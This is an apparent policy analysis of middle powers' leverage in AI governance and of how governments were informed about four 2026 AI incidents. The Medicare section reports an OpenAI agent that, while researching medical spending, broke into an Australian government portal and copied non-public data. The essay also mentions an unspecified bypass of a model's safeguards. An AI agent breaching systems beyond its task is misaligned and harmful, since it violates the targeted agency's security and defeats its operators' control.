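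The first is that these countries face the same threat. They mostly do, because ministries and hospitals around the world run the same commercial software. If an attacker's AI finds a flaw in an email server in Oslo, it can use the same flaw against a server in Ottawa an hour later.

Sharing information helps only if each country sees just part of the danger, as is usually the case in a large attack. The first victim's technical data can then help the next country block the attack. But the benefit depends on how quickly governments share the data, and they often hesitate because it reveals their own weaknesses or comes from secret sources.

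A third premise is that partners can provide help that a country could not arrange alone. Past crises in Costa Rica, Albania and Ukraine support this, but they are weaker evidence for cooperation among middle powers because all three countries had American help. Middle powers would have to show that they could do as much when the United States was unwilling to help or was itself part of the dispute.

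The last premise, which concerns influence rather than defence, is that AI companies and great powers will give a group of countries what they would refuse a single country. Cyber crises provide little evidence about this, because the opponent was a criminal gang or a hostile state whose permission nobody needed. A developer of frontier models is a supplier, usually in a friendly country, and can end the negotiation by withholding its product.

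Critics' strongest objection is that the signatories of the appeal have little computing power of their own and cannot stop a training run in the United States or inspect a laboratory in China. The signatories also have different amounts to lose. A Gulf state waiting for American chips will be reluctant to antagonise the US government, and European governments compete with each other for the same companies' data centres.

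### What they can bargain with

Middle powers' strongest asset is probably their customers, because AI developers need a great deal of revenue to pay for training. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Canada, Australia and others could adopt the same requirements at little extra cost to companies, which already have to meet them in Europe.

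Governments are also large customers. They could write a common clause into public contracts that requires a supplier to report any serious incident within 24 hours, wherever it happened. This needs no treaty and, in many countries, no new law. A company that refused would lose business in many countries at once. The clause would work badly if a few governments dropped it in return for a new data centre, so the governments would have to agree on it before companies made them separate offers.

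Chip machinery gives middle powers more leverage, at least in theory. Machines made by the Dutch company ASML depend on German mirrors and lasers. Japan supplies other essential equipment and materials, and South Korea makes much of the specialised memory. But ASML's machines also contain American technology, which gives the United States a say in who may buy them. Threatening to stop deliveries would take years to work, because the chips already in data centres would keep running, and it would hurt European companies and invite retaliation. These countries would do better to use their position to join negotiations on supervising computing power, where the suppliers' records of who owns the machines would be valuable.

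Expertise is relatively easy to share. Britain, Canada, France, Japan and Singapore all have AI testers, whose findings can change what customers buy, though they still need access to the models. Clingendael suggests that the Netherlands could become a centre for the legal governance of AI, because The Hague already hosts the International Court of Justice and other international legal bodies. Such a centre would be useful if governments took up the Paris Declaration's point about liability for damage across borders.

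The critics are right that middle powers can't decide how fast others develop frontier AI, and a new institution with verification powers would achieve little without the United States and China. But middle powers have a good chance of influencing the terms on which companies sell AI to them and how soon they hear about accidents. Shared incident reporting is the only one of the appeal's three demands that they could start on by themselves. The 26 governments could settle the details before the UN's next AI dialogue in May 2027, and invite Britain and Japan to take part.

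## What partners were told in four AI incidents of 2026

The governments behind the Norwegian–Finnish appeal want countries to share reports of serious AI incidents. Four events in 2026 tested existing arrangements. In April, Anthropic limited its best hacking model to a chosen group of users. In June, the US government cut off foreigners' access to two newer Anthropic models, and a week later an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used encryption. The clearest case of one government briefing another was in December, between the United States and Britain, whose security agencies had already been sharing secrets for decades when the two countries adopted AI strategies.

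### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice was less clear.

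A restricted release can help people who never use the model. If a software company uses the model to find and repair a flaw, all its customers get the repair, including a Dutch ministry as well as an American bank. But software that a government has built for itself won't be repaired this way unless someone with access to the model examines it. So it mattered which foreign governments and operators of essential services had access.

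A company decided who had access, so the usual diplomatic channels were of little use to a government that wanted it. In *Vragen van de leden Oualhadj en El Boujdaini*, two Dutch members of parliament, Oualhadj and El Boujdaini (2026), described Mythos as a model that select organisations in vital sectors had been using to find flaws before criminals did. They asked whether its sudden withdrawal in June had made Dutch or European users less secure.

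In *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*, Aerdts (2026) replied that defenders often don't need a frontier model, because independent research shows that other models can find vulnerabilities too. The Dutch cyber security centre was following the whole range of models and seeking contact with relevant organisations. Aerdts did not say whether any Dutch organisation, such as a bank, hospital or grid operator, was among the chosen users of Mythos.

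Australia's Department of Home Affairs similarly told government agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models", according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The department expected AI to shorten attacks from days to hours, but it advised agencies to respond by fixing long-neglected security basics.

Both governments were probably right about most attacks. Their advice was also convenient, since it made little sense to urge agencies to use a model they may not be able to get. Aerdts conceded that companies without the most advanced models might eventually become worse at finding and fixing their own flaws. The Dutch cabinet still urges restraint in relying on a non-European supplier for this work. Singapore, by contrast, decided to use the best available models for its defence.

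Britain was better placed than either country, at least on paper, because its AI Security Institute had access arrangements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as Oualhadj and El Boujdaini pointed out. But these arrangements are voluntary. Even binding ones for the institute would not have covered everyone who wanted help, because testing a model is different from using it to protect a country's hospitals.

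Governments did share general advice through one existing channel, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In June, Australia's cyber agency and its four partners in the alliance, among them Britain and the United States, signed a joint warning about AI-powered attacks. Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning* (2026) reported the warning on 23 June, at least seven weeks after Anthropic announced the model. According to Cyber Daily, the agencies advised organisations to remove unnecessary connections, install updates faster, deal with outdated systems, tighten access and rehearse for an attack. Anyone could follow this advice, including governments outside the alliance, but it did not give them access to the model or identify which of their systems the model could break.

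### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had safeguards to keep users from accessing its strongest hacking abilities, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and far fewer users.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm in Washington and 11:21 pm in The Hague, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department not to give any foreign national access to either model. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic said it therefore had to switch both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

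The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that customers could be using the models without realising it, because some business software automatically switches to the latest version. A foreign ministry that had never signed a contract with Anthropic might therefore still have lost a service.

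Oualhadj and El Boujdaini sent the Dutch government 23 questions on 17 June. They asked whether it had known beforehand about the decision or the risk of it, and how the United States had informed or consulted the Netherlands and the EU. Aerdts answered on 31 August that nobody had told the cabinet in advance. She confirmed that Dutch and European users had lost access because of an American decision that Europe had no say in and no way to appeal.

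Her answer settles the question only for the Dutch cabinet. She did not say what the European Commission knew or whether American officials called The Hague afterwards. The cabinet took two and a half months to give parliament this partial answer, and by then the order had been over for two months.

#### Why Washington acted alone

US officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and they feared that hostile users could reach the model's hacking abilities. The written order gave no details. Anthropic argued that the technique worked only in one narrow case and could produce similar results with other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted.

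Officials had reason to move quickly if the danger was as serious as they believed. Consulting dozens of allies would have taken time and let more people know that a bypass existed. But the Commerce Department could have warned its closest allies an hour before access ended, without describing the technique. A hospital or cyber security centre could have used that hour to switch to another model.

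The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic since the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Dean Ball, a former Trump official, could not tell whether the order was aimed at the company or came from extreme caution about security. He found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep Britain from using the best American models. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a weapon. The department did not publish its evidence, so foreign governments had no better way to judge the motive.

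How the United States restored access also mattered to allies. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, while foreign users waited. It lifted the controls on 30 June. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time ensuring that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests, but Lutnick did not mention the interests of allies who used it.

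Anthropic also promised to give US federal authorities its frontier models before release so they could look for weaknesses. It hoped this cooperation would be the start of a template for global coordination. For now, the arrangement means the US government will learn about a new model's dangers before other governments do.

#### What the Netherlands could do

On 12 June the Netherlands had no international AI strategy. Three weeks later, the cabinet promised to secure access to advanced models. The EU and the United States would normally have discussed an interruption in access at a regular forum, but their Trade and Technology Council had lapsed and nothing had replaced it. They still had a cyber dialogue, but it is not well suited to discussing an export order.

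Aerdts considered the direct economic damage small because the order was short and Dutch organisations could switch to Anthropic's older models, another American supplier or an open model. But she acknowledged that Europe had no model as good as Fable or Mythos, and that a similar decision in future could do more harm.

The cabinet has left most of the preparation to the organisations that use AI. A Dutch cyber security law that took effect on 15 August, two months after the shutdown, requires government bodies and operators of vital infrastructure to maintain a plan for continuing their services. Aerdts wrote that these plans must cover the loss of a frontier model where the organisation depends on one, but that it was not the government's job to write exit plans for these organisations. This is reasonable for a single hospital, which knows its own systems best, but works less well if every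 hospital plans to move to the same second supplier, which may also be American.

Parliament could not find out whether the cabinet had a wider plan. The cabinet still kept its analysis of dangerous dependencies secret, though Aerdts offered members a confidential briefing. She also repeated the strategy's promise to work with partners on access. The measures she listed did not include asking Washington for advance notice of the next order. Such a request would take little effort, and a friendly government would find it hard to refuse outright.

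### An email to a public inbox

A week after the order, early on 19 June, Australian time, OpenAI was using an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and copied public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or other personal information.

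Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of messages that the government released on 23 November at a senator's request.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew |
|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody, as far as the messages show |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
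| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness is real |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | The Australian public, after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raises the breach at the UN |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia. Part of the delay is understandable because the company was searching through billions of training and test runs and did not know what it would find. But the search does not explain the four weeks between the security team's written record and the company's email. OpenAI sent the email at 2:42 am to an address where the public reports security problems, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours.

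OpenAI described the breach as a "security vulnerability" and offered to brief the agency's staff. This must have looked like an ordinary tip from a researcher to someone sorting the inbox. The staff checked the weakness and began to repair it, which was the right response to a tip. But it took nine days for the people who handle such incidents to learn that an American company's AI had broken into a government system. Officials then worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

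Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late notice, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). By then, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, was investigating, and three other government systems may have been affected. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that other officials were also angry about the delay.

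#### Which channel should have worked?

Australia had several possible channels for such a warning, including the contacts with companies and the five-country working group in its cyber security plan. In April, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) had listed the new AI Safety Institute and international engagement among its responses to AI risk. OpenAI used none of these. The institute heard about the breach after the agency's own technicians did.

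The Five Eyes could not have helped unless one of its members knew. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. Two members of Congress had asked the company about similar cases after an earlier incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had refused to answer. It is unclear whether any American agency knew about the Medicare breach before Australia did, but the US government had no general right to be told. The five countries' cyber agencies published their warning about AI attacks in late June, only days after the agent had been inside an Australian system. At least four of the five governments presumably did not know about the breach at the time.

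The EU has a stronger rule because the AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported within 15 days, or within two days in the worst cases. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had reported that its agents hijacked a German wiki, but did not say when it received the report. Services Australia received its email on 10 September.

If a similar duty had applied in Australia and the period had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The gain is modest because a reporting period cannot start until the company notices what its agent has done. A duty to monitor agents while they run would have saved more time. The European rule would also not have protected Australia directly, since reports go to an office in Brussels, which would still have to pass them on.

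#### How Australia responded

By the end of September the Australian government had ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The Five Eyes agencies had given much the same advice in June. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that in October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal controls on agents.

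The prime minister's department (PM&C) also reviewed the government's own response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", but found the company constructive afterwards. It also found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed for an AI system that broke in without anyone intending it. Because staff weren't sure how new the problem was, they did not consider early on what it meant for policy or for relations with the company.

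The reviewers recommended closer contact with AI companies, including staff exchanges, and asked the government to consider a duty to report incidents within a fixed time. They also wanted frontier companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, which would give the government more influence over them. This could help, but a government competing for a company's investment may become slower to punish it.

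On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Australia will create an AI safety regulator and make AI companies report hacks. But *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) says there is no reporting rule yet and no start date. The government expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Until it passes, the next warning will again depend on the company's judgement, unless Britain's Manchester Compact produces a common reporting deadline first.

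### Weaknesses in encryption

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. Both may be right if the weakness is serious for secrets that must stay safe for many years but hard for an ordinary criminal to use.

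Anthropic and OpenAI explained on 5 December that they had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they have always existed, and users have to move to different methods because no software update can remove them. The companies said that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected, and both brought forward their own switch to these standards to the first half of 2027.

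The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it "on what to disclose and when". They have not named the affected algorithms and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long the government knew before anyone else did.

Britain was among the partners that learned more than the public. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the United States briefed Britain's cyber security agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Like the Americans, the British agency saw no immediate threat. Its confirmation also gave other countries a second government's opinion on a claim they could not check.

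It is unclear when the briefing took place, how much technical detail the British received and which other allies got the same information. It is also unclear whether the British agency could have learned of the flaws directly from the companies.

#### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep the details secret. Governments and banks will need months or years to replace the weak algorithm, and an attacker who knew which one it was could concentrate on it in the meantime. Publishing the method could also let anyone use what two well-guarded laboratories discovered. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the companies nevertheless recommended a faster move to the new standards, so users can protect themselves without knowing the flaw.

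Telling a government first was also sensible. Security researchers usually warn the maker of a faulty product before warning the public, but a mathematical method in worldwide use has no single maker to warn. American agencies have the experts to check the claim and the authority to order changes in federal networks.

Those agencies also have a conflict of interest that foreign governments will notice. The NSA protects American secrets and reads other countries' messages, and a weakness that few people understand could help it read them. Nothing in the public statements suggests that the agency is using the discoveries this way. It urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch, which is consistent with a focus on defence. But an ally that doesn't know the algorithm or the date of the discovery has to trust that the agency isn't using it to spy.

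Partners without a briefing could still act, because the new standards are public and a ministry in The Hague or Canberra can adopt them without American permission. But without knowing which algorithms are affected, it cannot sensibly decide which systems to replace first. If the flaw affects one common way of signing software updates, for instance, systems that use it should be replaced before those that use a different method. A confidential list of affected algorithms, shared with a few officials in each allied country, would have made the work much more efficient, though each extra recipient would also have increased the risk of a leak.

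### Planned and actual channels

The table compares the channels that governments had planned or already possessed with the way the news travelled.

| Event | Channel that should have carried the news | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | The cyber agencies' contacts with AI companies and with each other | Anthropic chose the users; the Five Eyes agencies later gave general advice |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Talks between the EU and the United States | The Dutch cabinet had no advance notice; Anthropic announced the shutdown itself |
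| Medicare breach | The AI Safety Institute and the government's contacts with companies | OpenAI emailed a public inbox after 83 days |
| Weak cryptography | Security cooperation between allies | The United States briefed Britain, at an unknown date |

What partners were told seems to have depended more on who held the information, and whether they wanted the partner to act on it, than on close ties with Washington. Australia and Britain belong to the same intelligence alliance, yet one got a briefing from the United States and the other got an email from a company. British users also lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June, along with everyone else.

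In December, US agencies had the information and a reason to share it, because weak encryption in London could expose the American secrets that Britain handles. In June, the Commerce Department had little to gain from warning its allies, since they couldn't help make the order work better. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had the information and an obvious reason to be embarrassed, and no American or Australian law set a deadline for sharing it.

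Four incidents are a small sample, and all of them became public. Intelligence agencies may have shared other warnings about AI that worked and so never became public, and a fair count of successes and failures would include them. Still, those successes would probably involve attackers and spies, which these agencies have watched together for decades. The Australian reviewers found that even good procedures for handling attacks did not work for an agent that nobody had told to attack.

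The remedies also differ. Australia can fix much of its problem alone by giving AI companies a staffed emergency contact and requiring them to use it. The Dutch need Washington to promise them at least a phone call before the next order takes effect. For cryptography, the existing channel needs more recipients, and American officials will have to decide which allies to trust with the name of a broken algorithm.
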